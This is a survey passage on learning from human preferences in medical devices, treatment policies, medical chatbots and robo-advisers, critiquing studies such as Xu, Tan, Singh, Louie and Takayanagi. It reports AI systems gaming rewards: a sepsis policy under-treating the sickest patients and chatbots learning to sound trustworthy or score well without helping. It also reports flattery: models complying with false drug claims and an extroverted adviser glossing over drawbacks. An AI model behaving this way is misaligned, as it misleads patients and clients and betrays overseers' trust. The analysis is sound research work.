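Users may choose a comfortable setting over a more useful one. In *Hip exoskeleton assistance with machine-learning-based state estimation improves gait kinematics*, people with Parkinson's disease chose their own level of assistance. The exoskeleton increased their hips' range of movement by 3.2 degrees, compared with the 5.3 degrees typically lost to the disease. Stronger assistance was associated with a larger increase, so the researchers think that people's perception of the device and its comfort limited the benefit. They suggest giving people more time to get used to it, which might change what feels comfortable. A program that aimed only to match first-day preferences would not account for that possible change.

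Falls are too rare to measure in a short session of comparisons. The LineCoSpar study included 180 walks before its final test. Even with no falls in those walks, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 60, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A gait can also feel pleasant on a level laboratory floor but fail on wet pavement. In the Atalante studies, protection against falling came mainly from the engineers, who had computed stable gaits before anyone gave a preference.

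Strain can take weeks to appear, but the eWalk participants judged each pattern after 20 seconds. A strap that rubs slightly or a hip that twists a little too far might not affect their answers. A wearer without sensation in her legs might not notice either problem even after an hour, so someone would have to inspect her skin and measure the load on her joints.

When only the user's preferences are collected, the interests of people nearby can be missed. An exoskeleton wearer might feel steadier with a wide step that leaves less room for a nurse walking beside her, and a drone could fly a loop that looks beautiful to the person judging it but passes too close to a spectator. If designers first limit step width and flight area, the person comparing options can choose freely within those limits without having to represent everyone nearby.

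## Treatment decisions, medical devices and medical chatbots

The exoskeleton studies asked wearers for their own preferences. Elsewhere in medicine, people have compared settings of implanted stimulators and answers from medical chatbots, but studies of treatment policies have usually taken preferences from a written rule or old records instead of asking people.

### What a treatment reward leaves out

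The simplest reward for a treatment policy depends only on survival. One well-known sepsis system, for example, received +100 points if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out that such a reward can't express secondary aims, such as a shorter hospital stay or a lower cost. It also arrives only at the end, so the program has to work out which of many doses contributed to the outcome.

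Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which can encourage the wrong behavior. An earlier sepsis policy lost points when a patient's organ-failure score was high or rising, and it learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its designers attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the records, but Riachi and colleagues report another explanation. The severe cases had received aggressive treatment and also had high organ-failure scores, so aggressive treatment coincided with low rewards. The records contained no untreated severe cases to show that withholding treatment was worse.

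Penalising only changes in the score would have been safer because, with no discounting, this is a form of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A penalty for the level of the score adds up for as long as the patient is ill and stops if she dies. The penalty for death must therefore outweigh all the further penalties from her staying alive and ill.

A policy with more freedom could exploit the reward in other ways. For example, if it also ordered blood tests, it could avoid bad results by ordering no tests.

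People also give different weight to considerations such as side effects, expense, time, over-treatment and the limits of a patient's insurance, which Xu, Kamra and Liu list in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. As with the hospital delivery robot, a doctor or patient could say which of two courses of treatment went better without giving each consideration a weight.

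### A written rule in the doctor's place

Xu and colleagues tested this idea on simulated patients with cancer or sepsis, but no doctor or patient made the comparisons. In the cancer simulation, a policy chose one of four drug doses each month for six months. Larger doses shrank the tumour but raised toxicity. Two policies treated the same simulated patient, and a rule compared the results.

One version of the rule ranked survival above death and counted any other pair as a tie. Another version also ranked pairs of survivors, placing the one with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity first. The program fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these answers and used it to train both policies. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

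| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Written reward: +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Written reward: best weighted sum of survival and side effects | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Comparisons by survival only | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Comparisons by survival, then side effects | 31.3% | 0.39 |

Survival was just over two percentage points higher with the comparisons than with the best weighted sum. Results with the weighted sum varied by more than that between runs (a standard deviation of 3.4 points), so chance may explain part of the difference. Results with the comparisons varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when the rule included side effects.

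Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the comparison rule's priorities. The rule always puts survival first, so it needs no weights. When they instead treated tumour size and toxicity as separate aims and tried 37 combinations of weights, some policies achieved small tumours or low toxicity, but many patients died under them. The rule is convenient for a designer, but the researchers wrote it themselves. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of writing down a goal and, like Sim-OPRL's sepsis experiment, can't show whether doctors' judgements would add anything.

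Putting survival first is also a controversial choice. A patient with advanced cancer might accept a slightly higher risk of death in return for six months without severe side effects. The rule can't represent her preference, although trade-offs like hers are the main reason to learn people's preferences.

How ties were handled mattered a great deal. With survival as the only goal, both simulated patients in a pair usually had the same outcome, so only about 2,000 of every 10,000 pairs had a winner. Many earlier methods discarded ties. When Xu and colleagues did the same, the reward model learned false preferences, giving one of two equally bad courses a 75% chance of being better. Setting the target for ties to one half corrected this and raised survival above 30%. This result also fits Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties in people's judgments help at the start of training.

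In the sepsis simulation, the policy had access to 8 of the 19 variables that determined a patient's condition. It chose when to run two-hour blood purification sessions between the 5th and 18th hours. Training on comparisons led to slightly better survival than training on the written reward, with 7% to 15% fewer sessions. A weighted reward led to the fewest sessions, but survival fell.

All of these policies were trained by interacting freely with new simulated patients, so they did not have to learn from incomplete records. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reward learned in simulation could later transfer to real care. Their evidence is that a reward model trained with two-hour sessions gave a better starting point when sessions lasted four hours, which is a small change compared with moving from a simulator to a hospital.

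### Drawing on a glucose record

People with type 1 diabetes are unusually well placed to judge their own treatment because they spend years learning how meals, exercise and insulin affect them. Many use a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes PAINT, a system designed to let these users teach the pump's controller.

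In PAINT, a person draws a curve beneath a chart of her past glucose, insulin and meals, high where things were going as she wanted and low where they weren't. Contractors drew similar curves for ReQueST's apple collector. A reward model learns to predict the curve and then scores the rest of her records. PAINT doesn't ask her to compare records because insulin acts over several hours, so a choice between two long glucose records would show little about which dose made one of them better.

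The safety limit comes from a second controller, which PAINT trains first with a standard measure of the risk from high and low glucose. PAINT then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the average of

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - \pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\big)^2.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the new policy's dose, $\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the cautious controller's dose, and $Q$ is the total future reward implied by the person's curve. She sets $\lambda$ with a slider. If each extra unit of insulin raises $Q$ by $q$, the best dose exceeds the cautious dose by $\lambda q / 2$, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the difference between them.

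Emerson and colleagues describe this as constraining the controller to a verifiably safe strategy. The formula is weaker than that, because it penalizes unusual doses but doesn't forbid them. A strong preference could still produce a dangerous dose if the slider were set high enough. A real pump would also need a fixed maximum dose that the slider can't change.

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on a virtual adult, adolescent and child, using a simulator that the American drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal tests of glucose controllers. Formulas generated the curves, so nobody with diabetes took part.

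The paper's headline result is a 15% reduction in glucose risk compared with a controller of a common commercial type. The average reductions in its two main comparisons work out at about 9% and 17%. About three quarters of the second improvement came from one goal, spending more time in the healthy glucose range. The commercial-style controller had only one adjustable setting, its glucose target, and the setting that best met this goal carried a high risk.

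PAINT also did not always follow instructions. In one test, the curve rewarded larger insulin doses during the two hours before regular meals. The share of time in the healthy range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but mostly because PAINT gave more insulin after the meal. The controller that generated the records had varied its doses about twice as much after meals as before them, so the records contained little information about the effect of early doses.

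PAINT still performed well when Emerson and colleagues reversed 80% of the labels, and it deteriorated significantly only when they reversed all of them. They count this as a strength, but if a controller works about as well with most of its labels reversed, the labels may not be contributing much. Shin and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the rewards in recorded data with a constant. Emerson and colleagues suggest that their test goals were already close to the goals of the recorded controller. Someone with a more unusual goal might find that her curve had little effect.

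### Finding preferences in discharge summaries

Doctors already write down how a patient's treatment went. Tan and colleagues' system, CN-PR, uses a language model to turn these discharge summaries into comparisons. The model scores each stay from 1 to 5:

- 1 for a sudden death with some sign that it was avoidable
- 2 for death after a long or irreversible decline
- 3 for survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dependence on dialysis
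- 4 for partial recovery
- 5 for good recovery.

It also gives each summary a relevance score $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the summary describes the treatment of sepsis in detail. The program treats a stay with a higher score as preferred to one with a lower score. If stays $i$ and $j$ have scores $y_i > y_j$, the loss for the pair is

$$w_{ij} \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\big), \qquad w_{ij} = (y_i - y_j)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j.$$

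With $w_{ij} = 1$ and $m_{ij} = 0$, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The margin $m_{ij}$ grows with the difference between the scores, so training pushes a good recovery further above a sudden death than above a partial recovery. The weights make a gap of four points count four times as much as a gap of one. A pair of summaries with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.5 counts 0.45 times as much as it would if both were fully relevant.

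The scores therefore restore some of the information that comparisons lose about how much better one outcome is than another. But the scale treats the step from a sudden death to a slow one as equal to the step from partial recovery to good recovery. Both the ranking and the distances between outcomes come from the researchers' instructions to the language model. Some patients would rank a quick death above survival on a ventilator, and the doctors who wrote the summaries weren't asked about the scale.

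The language model scored the summaries much as clinicians did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the clinicians who checked a sample was 0.910, compared with 0.917 among the clinicians. This is good evidence that the scores match the text, but it does not show whether the treatment caused the outcome.

This gap is serious because each treatment record covers at most 72 hours around the sepsis diagnosis, while the summary describes the whole hospital stay. Intensive care alone could last 21 days. If a patient recovers from sepsis but has a stroke in the second week, a low score for her stay counts against the fluids and drugs she received in the first three days. The relevance score should reduce this problem, since it is lower for stays dominated by other conditions. Leaving it out weakened the links between the learned reward and patients' outcomes.

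Tan and colleagues couldn't try their policy on patients, so they measured how far doctors' actual doses had differed from its recommendations. Larger differences were associated with worse outcomes, after adjusting for age and for how ill patients were at the start. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support during the first week, a stronger link than for any of the policies trained on hand-written rewards. It was also associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, similar to the result for a policy trained on survival alone. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

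Hidden confounding could explain these results. The policy usually recommends modest treatment, so doctors depart from it mainly by giving more, as they would when a patient gets worse. The analysis adjusts for the patient's condition at the start but not for a later decline. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only associations.

They compared their policy with one that chose doses at random. The random policy showed only weak links, so not every policy looks good on this test. A stricter check would use a policy that always recommends very little treatment, because it might look good for the wrong reason.

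### When a doctor rejects the advice

Hospitals collect another kind of judgement whenever a doctor overrides a computer's recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Designers usually treat these overrides as failures to be reduced. The paper proposes treating each one as a comparison in which a doctor who knows the patient preferred her own choice to the program's.

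In some ways this is better than comparing clips. The doctor can choose an option that the program never evaluated, and if she only adjusts the recommended dose, the adjustment shows whether she prefers a higher or lower one. The patient's later condition provides some evidence about whether she was right. Nobody has to be paid to answer questions, because doctors provide the answers during their ordinary work.

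An override can have many causes. Singh and colleagues give the example of a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure. An experienced doctor accepts the recommendation after checking the patient's kidneys and potassium. A nurse practitioner agrees that the drug is right but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a heart specialist. A third clinician accepts it because she accepts nearly everything. A simple program would count two votes for the drug and one against, though only the first clinician really judged it.

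Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types and propose a different response to each.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the program should change |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor knows something the program doesn't | The patient admits to skipping her pills | Its information about the patient |
| The doctor disagrees | Her potassium is too high for the drug | The reward model |
| There isn't time | The doctor will discuss it next week | Nothing |
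| A local rule forbids it | A specialist must approve the drug | Its information about the clinic |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | He has never prescribed the drug | Its estimate of his skill |

Money and fear of blame can also affect the decision. When a clinic earns a fee for each visit, a referral brings in revenue and may protect the doctor from liability. Singh and colleagues therefore include the payment contract in the reward model, so the same treatment can have different values under different contracts. This may predict doctors' choices better, but it also mixes the patient's benefit with the clinic's income, and a hospital's system could recommend referral because it is profitable.

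The program doesn't observe the reason for an override, so it has to infer one. The proposed method gives each clinician a skill score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa.$$

Here $r$ is the recommended treatment and $a'$ is the clinician's own choice. Skilled clinicians have a higher $\beta$, so in the formula, their choices follow the true values more closely. The training loss also weights each answer by $\beta$.

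This is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which a program stops recommending a good treatment because most clinicians don't feel able to give it. Suppose 70% of clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and refer the patient, while 30% have a skill of 0.9 and prescribe the drug. When the model rates the two options equally, each answer's influence on training is proportional to $\beta^2$, because $\beta$ appears both in the formula and as a weight. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.3 for the clinicians who refer and 1 for those who prescribe. The referrals then have a total influence of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.063$ and the prescriptions $0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.3$, so the program learns to recommend the drug.

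With $\beta_0 = 2$, however, the strengths are about 3.4 and 2.5, and the program learns to recommend referral. Singh and colleagues say that their method resists suppression bias by construction, but this holds only if the constants give skilled clinicians enough extra weight.

Estimating skill is harder still. The program rates clinicians as skilled if the current reward model predicts their choices well, then refits the model with more weight on those clinicians, and repeats. If the first reward model has learned from the unsure majority, it will predict their referrals well, so the program will rate them as skilled. It will rate the experts who prescribe the drug as unskilled and give them less weight in the next round.

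Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, then starting again if its preferred treatments are associated with worse results. But, as in the sepsis study, doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so outcomes reflect the severity of the illness as well as the effect of the treatment. Separating the two requires careful statistical methods, which the paper doesn't develop.

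Mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the program wrongly stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or override that recommendation, so there is no new feedback to correct the error. The override rate may even fall, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the program rates poorly and keeping track of those it has stopped making.

The proposal came out of the team's work with clinics that use such a system, but the team hasn't yet published a test of its predictions. A simpler version would ask doctors for their reason when they override the system, as DROPJ asked its drivers whether a clip was safe. Doctors can easily report a missed pill or a clinic rule, but they may be less willing to write "I wasn't sure how" or "I was afraid of being sued".

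### The frequency that two patients preferred

Patients with implanted stimulators can feel at least some of the effects themselves. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Tuning the pulses can take 50 hours or more, and Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* that clinicians still mostly adjust these devices by asking patients how they feel.

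*Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) compared patients' preferences with a physical measurement. The study had only two participants, a 53-year-old man and a 39-year-old woman, both with stiffness as a main symptom. A motorised handle turned each participant's forearm back and forth and measured how strongly it resisted. The researchers varied the frequency of the stimulation pulses and kept their strength and width constant.

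Each participant tried 12 frequencies during one visit. After each change, a researcher asked whether the new frequency felt better than the previous one, considering both symptoms and side effects. The program then fitted a preference curve to each person's 11 comparisons, with the same kind of model that CoSpar uses for exoskeletons.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency with the least stiffness | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
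| Frequency set by the clinic | 125 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Preferred frequency | 70 Hz | 89 Hz |

Both participants had the least stiffness at the highest frequency they tested or could tolerate. However, they preferred much lower frequencies, around the lowest that achieved about 80% of the greatest reduction in stiffness.

Louie and colleagues think the participants noticed effects that the handle couldn't measure. High frequencies can make it harder to find words, and stimulation can affect mood. A patient may sensibly give up a fifth of the possible relief from stiffness to speak more easily. On this view, the participants' preferences were a better guide than the measurements because they covered more of what mattered to them.

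Participants had about four minutes to get used to each frequency, so they couldn't judge effects that take days to develop. The program also chose most of the frequencies to learn about stiffness, not preference, and 11 answers is not many for locating the peak of a curve. The researchers didn't report which side effects participants had felt, so the explanation about speech and mood is a guess. They also didn't test whether participants still liked their preferred setting after a month at home.

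The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. For the second participant, the model's stiffness estimates above about 85 Hz were not clearly different from the minimum. Her preferred 89 Hz falls inside that range, so she may have accepted almost no extra stiffness. For the first participant, the range began at about 102 Hz, well above his preferred 70 Hz, so he probably did accept more stiffness.

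So the handle measured stiffness better than the participants could, though they were better judges of how the stimulation felt that afternoon. Neither the measurements nor the participants' judgments could show which setting would leave the participants better off after a year. A clinician could use the handle to find which frequencies control stiffness well enough, then let the patient choose among those.

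In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (2021), people with spinal cord injuries compared settings of their implanted stimulators. Models fitted to some of their answers predicted other answers better than chance.

### Chatbots that patients trust

Comparing pairs of outputs is an easier way to train medical chatbots than treatment policies. A clinician can read two answers to the same question in a few minutes, and a bad answer harms nobody if only the clinician sees it. Zhongjing, a Chinese medical language model from 2023, went through the full training loop, in which people with medical training ranked its answers.

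Patients' comparisons would be much cheaper, but patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed answers from doctors and from a language model to 300 people without medical training. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to sound trustworthy without becoming more accurate.

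Patients may also ask for something false. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five language models requests based on a mistake about drugs, such as a request for a note telling people to replace a brand-name drug with its generic equivalent because the brand is unsafe, even though the two are the same medicine. Some models complied every time, although they could match the brand and generic names when asked directly. Further training and clearer instructions made them refuse more often.

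This resembles the flattery that OpenAI found in GPT‑4o, but the experiment doesn't show that training on preferences caused it. The models had gone through several kinds of training, and any that rewards following instructions could have the same effect.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) grades chatbot answers by written criteria instead of a general preference. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria that add or subtract points for the chatbot's next answer in each. If someone describes crushing chest pain, for example, a physician might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that calls for an ambulance but doesn't ask about timing earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%.

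Two answers that tell him to wait would both score badly, because each is scored against a fixed standard, which comparisons lack. The criteria also show why an answer was bad, and a confident or flattering tone earns no points unless a physician has chosen to reward it. HealthBench is a test, but developers can also train a chatbot on criteria like these.

Someone has to decide in advance what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth, which is the work that comparisons were supposed to avoid. This is easier for one conversation than for all of medicine, but a physician writing the criteria can still forget something. Another language model does the scoring, so a chatbot trained this way could learn to score well without helping the patient.

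## Investment advice and risk preferences

Financial advisers cannot write down how much risk a client ought to want in the way that physicians can write down what a good answer about chest pain contains. Investments with higher expected returns usually carry larger possible losses, and two sensible people with the same savings may choose differently between them. Trading programs are usually trained to maximize something easier to measure than a client's risk preference. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviews 167 publications and describes rewards such as profit and the *Sharpe ratio*, which is an investment's return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

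An adviser who wants to serve a particular client also needs her *risk aversion*, $\gamma$. In a common model, she values a portfolio at its expected return minus $\gamma/2$ times its variance. Suppose she splits her savings between stocks and a safe asset. If stocks have an expected excess return of $m$ over the safe asset and a volatility (yearly standard deviation) of $\sigma$, the best share to hold in stocks is

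$$w^{*} = \frac{m}{\gamma \sigma^2}.$$

Doubling her risk aversion halves this share. The adviser can also use the formula in reverse to work out her risk aversion from the share she chooses.

### Asking first and trading later

Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, built a learning method on this idea. A robo-adviser is a program that manages people's investments, and most firms that run one assess their clients with a questionnaire. The program in this model instead watches which portfolios a client picks. Each month it does the following:

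1. It identifies the state of the market, which can have low, medium or high volatility.
2. If it has asked the client fewer than $C$ times in that state, it asks her to choose a portfolio. It works out the risk aversion that would make her choice the best one, then averages this figure with those from her earlier choices in the same state.
3. Otherwise, it uses the average to choose a portfolio for her.

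When the program asks the client to choose, she has to research the market first. Alsabah and colleagues put this at one hour a month, worth $29.51 at the median American income, or about 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. The designer fixes $C$ in advance, so the program doesn't weigh this cost again each month.

The researchers prove that, with high probability, the program performs almost as well as one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start, in all but a limited number of months. The proof relies on several assumptions:

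- The client makes mistakes, but her choices are right on average, and the program knows how widely they vary.
- Her risk aversion depends only on the state of the market and never changes otherwise.
- The program knows the distribution of returns in each state and how likely the market is to move between states.
- Each portfolio is the best choice for only one level of risk aversion, so her choice reveals the level she acted on.

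Alsabah and colleagues say the analysis extends easily to clients who are wrong on average, but the program would presumably have to know the size of the bias.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations, with no real investors, using market figures based on American data. The simulated clients were very erratic. A client in the middle of the range would ideally hold 41% in stocks in a medium-volatility market, but her monthly choices would vary at random between 26% and 96%. One of the paper's bounds requires about 24,800 choices to find such a client's exact level of risk aversion in a single market state with 95% confidence. The simulations used five choices per state, and the program still came close to the best possible performance within two years.

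Five choices are enough because small errors in the stock share do little harm in this model. After five choices, the program would typically put between 35% and 48% of this client's savings in stocks. The error costs her the equivalent of about 0.003% of her savings a month, so it would take more than ten years to recover the cost of a sixth question. This is encouraging for learning from a few answers, if the assumptions hold.

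In the simulations, the program did better than clients who invested alone, even when their time was valued at zero, because it averaged out their mistakes. But the model treats every departure from a client's average as a mistake. If a client moved into safer assets because she had just lost her job, averaging would undo a sensible decision.

### The same choice from two different clients

A client's choice of portfolio reveals her level of risk aversion only if she and the program expect the same returns. Suppose she holds half her savings in stocks, which have a volatility of 20%. If she expects an excess return of 5%, her risk aversion is $0.05 / (0.5 \times 0.04) = 2.5$. If she expects only 3%, it is 1.5, and the program can't tell which is right from her holdings alone.

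Asking her to compare other mixtures of the same two assets wouldn't settle the matter. The values that the two kinds of client give to a stock share of $w$ are

$$0.05w - 0.05w^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.03w - 0.03w^2.$$

The second is always 0.6 times the first, so both clients rank every possible share in the same order. The pessimist might hesitate more, but how the program interprets that hesitation depends on the formula it assumes.

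The mistake matters once the program invests on its own forecast. Suppose it correctly expects 3%, while the client expects 5%, has a risk aversion of 2.5, and holds half her money in stocks. The program infers from this that her risk aversion is 1.5 and keeps her at 50%, but at a 3% expected return she should hold only 30%. If the forecasts are reversed and she still chooses 50%, the program makes the opposite mistake and keeps her at 50% when 83% would suit her.

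An adviser can avoid some of this confusion by stating the odds. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) proposes a method in which the program first explains its view of the market, then describes a portfolio by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client scores how well the portfolio suits her and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. In the model, one accurate score is enough to identify her risk aversion. If her scores are erratic, the program can average the estimates they imply.

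Averaging made a large difference in simulations where clients sometimes suffered an emotional or health-related shock. In one run, when the program used only the latest answer, its score fell from 99.4% to 43.1% between one recommendation and the next. With averaging, the score at the same point was 97.6%. The simulated clients all accepted the program's view of the market, but a real client who expects a crash may call a portfolio too aggressive for that reason alone. Asking what return she expects, and how sure she is, would help separate her forecast from her taste for risk.

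### Large losses and average rewards

Variance is also a crude measure of what many clients fear. Suppose portfolio A has a 95% chance of gaining 10% and a 5% chance of losing 50%, while portfolio B has a 95% chance of gaining 6% and a 5% chance of losing 10%. A's average return is 7% and B's is 5.2%, so a program that maximises average return picks A, even for a client who dreads losing half her savings.

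Maximising the average reward can still be right for an investor if the reward gives a large loss a low enough score. But the usual reward model scores each step separately and adds the scores, so it can't give a bad month a lower score for following five other bad months unless the state includes the investor's losses so far.

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, change both parts of the method. Their reward model scores a whole trajectory at once, and the policy aims to improve the worst outcomes instead of the average. One such aim is *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

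$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_X^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

Here $F_X^{-1}(\tau)$ is the outcome at the upper boundary of the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. Over the worst 5% of cases, portfolio A averages −50% and B averages −10%. Over the worst 10%, A averages −20% and B averages −2%. At $\alpha = 1$ the measure is the ordinary average, which is higher for A. The two portfolios tie at $\alpha = 0.55$.

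A program can apply this measure to the final total (the *static* version) or at every step (the *nested* version). Suppose an investment gains 10 points in a good year and loses 30 in a bad one, and one year in ten is bad. Over two years, the static version gives −24, the average total in the worst 10% of cases. The nested version gives −60 because it treats both years as bad, which happens only 1% of the time. A client could easily find that too cautious, and the nested version is also harder to explain.

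Like Sim-OPRL, the algorithm collects comparisons between the results of policies that could still be the best, but it runs those policies in the real world, which would mean experimenting with a client's money. The researchers prove that the average shortfall shrinks as the algorithm collects more comparisons. In the static version, their upper bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so it is 20 times as high for the worst 5% of cases ($\alpha = 0.05$) as for the ordinary average ($\alpha = 1$).

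A bigger limitation for financial advice is that the designer of RA-PbRL has to set $\alpha$, which determines how much weight the worst cases get. The algorithm uses people's comparisons to learn which trajectories they prefer, but an adviser would still have to find out how cautious the client is. The tests used a small invented environment and a simulated running robot, not investments.

### How steady risk preferences are

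Learning a client's risk aversion is useful only if that aversion stays roughly the same and doesn't depend too much on how the adviser measures it. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett in which the same investors filled in six standard risk questionnaires. The results correlated only weakly, so a client's portfolio could depend on which firm's form she filled in. They also cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, so any method based on imagined portfolios may overestimate how much risk a client will accept.

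*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives two common benchmarks for measures of risk preference. Scores on two tests of the same trait should have a correlation of at least 0.5, and scores on the same test taken a week or two apart should have a correlation of about 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 is modest. If the scores follow bell curves, someone who is more cautious than 84% of people on one test would, on average, be more cautious than about 69% on the other.

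The evidence on whether risk preferences stay stable over longer periods is mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and found that stability varied considerably with the type of measure, the kind of risk and people's ages. An earlier review, cited in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, concluded that attitudes to risk are moderately stable. An adviser could reasonably start from last year's estimate of a client's risk preferences, but should check it before making a large change to the client's portfolio.

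Some apparent changes in risk aversion may be changes in beliefs. Alsabah and colleagues report that clients of Betterment, a large robo-adviser, tended to take more risk after the market had done well. The model therefore gives each client a separate risk aversion for each state of the market. But those clients may have been as cautious as before and expected the rise to continue. If so, a program that follows their choices will buy more stocks because clients expect a rise that its own model doesn't predict.

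### Advice that users like

Conversation is another way to find out what clients want. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and gave each the story of an invented investor to play. A language model interviewed the participants about their preferences, then discussed four stocks with them, one stock at a time. The participants then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's ranking for that investor.

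The model captured 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies, it captured only 53%, close to chance. Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" stocks, and the model sometimes replaced what they had told it with something they hadn't said.

These mistakes made the advice worse. When the model had understood most of a user's preferences, the user's ranking of stocks had an average correlation of 0.48 with the expert's. When it hadn't, the correlation was −0.23, so users tended to favour the wrong stocks. With an unpersonalised version that ignored preferences, the correlation was 0.11. Yet users rated the personalised and unpersonalised advisers about equally on six of seven questions, including whether the adviser understood their needs.

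The researchers also compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.179 |

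According to the paper's abstract, users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser despite its worse advice. The difference in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant, though users were clearly more willing to use that adviser. The difference in quality is also uncertain, because with only four stocks to rank and about 30 people, two equally good advisers could easily differ by 0.14 by chance. A safer reading is that users preferred the extroverted adviser although it helped them no more than the other, and possibly less.

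Clients' approval is therefore a poor basis for training an adviser, for much the same reason as with the flattering version of ChatGPT. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Newer ones may be better at finding out what people want, but that wouldn't make inexperienced investors better at recognising bad advice. The participants also had none of their own money at stake, and might have been more careful if they had.

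### Being able to afford a loss

Even a perfect estimate of a client's risk aversion leaves out facts that an adviser needs. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, an adviser must ask about a client's risk tolerance and other objectives, her ability to bear losses and the rest of her financial situation, and her knowledge and experience. The detailed rules treat these as separate tests. A recommendation must meet the client's objectives, and she must be able to afford the risk and understand it.

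Under a 2019 interpretation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an investment adviser should at least make reasonable inquiries into an ordinary client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals.

Suppose two clients each have $40,000, and both like to keep half of it in stocks. If stocks fall by 40%, each loses $8,000. One has a secure salary and won't need the money for twenty years. The other must pay $36,000 for a house in the spring and would now be $4,000 short. They could answer every question about portfolios identically, because willingness to take a risk differs from the ability to absorb a loss. To keep $36,000 after such a fall, the second client can hold at most $10,000 in stocks, a quarter of her savings. An adviser could set this limit first and use her preferences to choose within it.

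In 2019, Alsabah and colleagues described some firms that combined facts about a client's circumstances with questions about attitudes. Wealthfront, for example, asked about years to retirement and the ratio of income to expenses. Singapore's financial regulator had also proposed that robo-advisers resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client, which could reveal that the client had lost a job.

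### Who has answered the questions

*Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization* (Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre, 2026) comes close to the usual form of preference learning. The researchers trained a policy to trade ten large American stocks, with adjustable weights for the Sharpe ratio and for environmental, social and governance scores from three agencies. A portfolio manager is meant to set the weights by comparing 28 pairs of portfolios, but in the experiments a language model answered as an imaginary manager from Europe, Asia, America or Texas. The researchers also generated the agencies' scores themselves.

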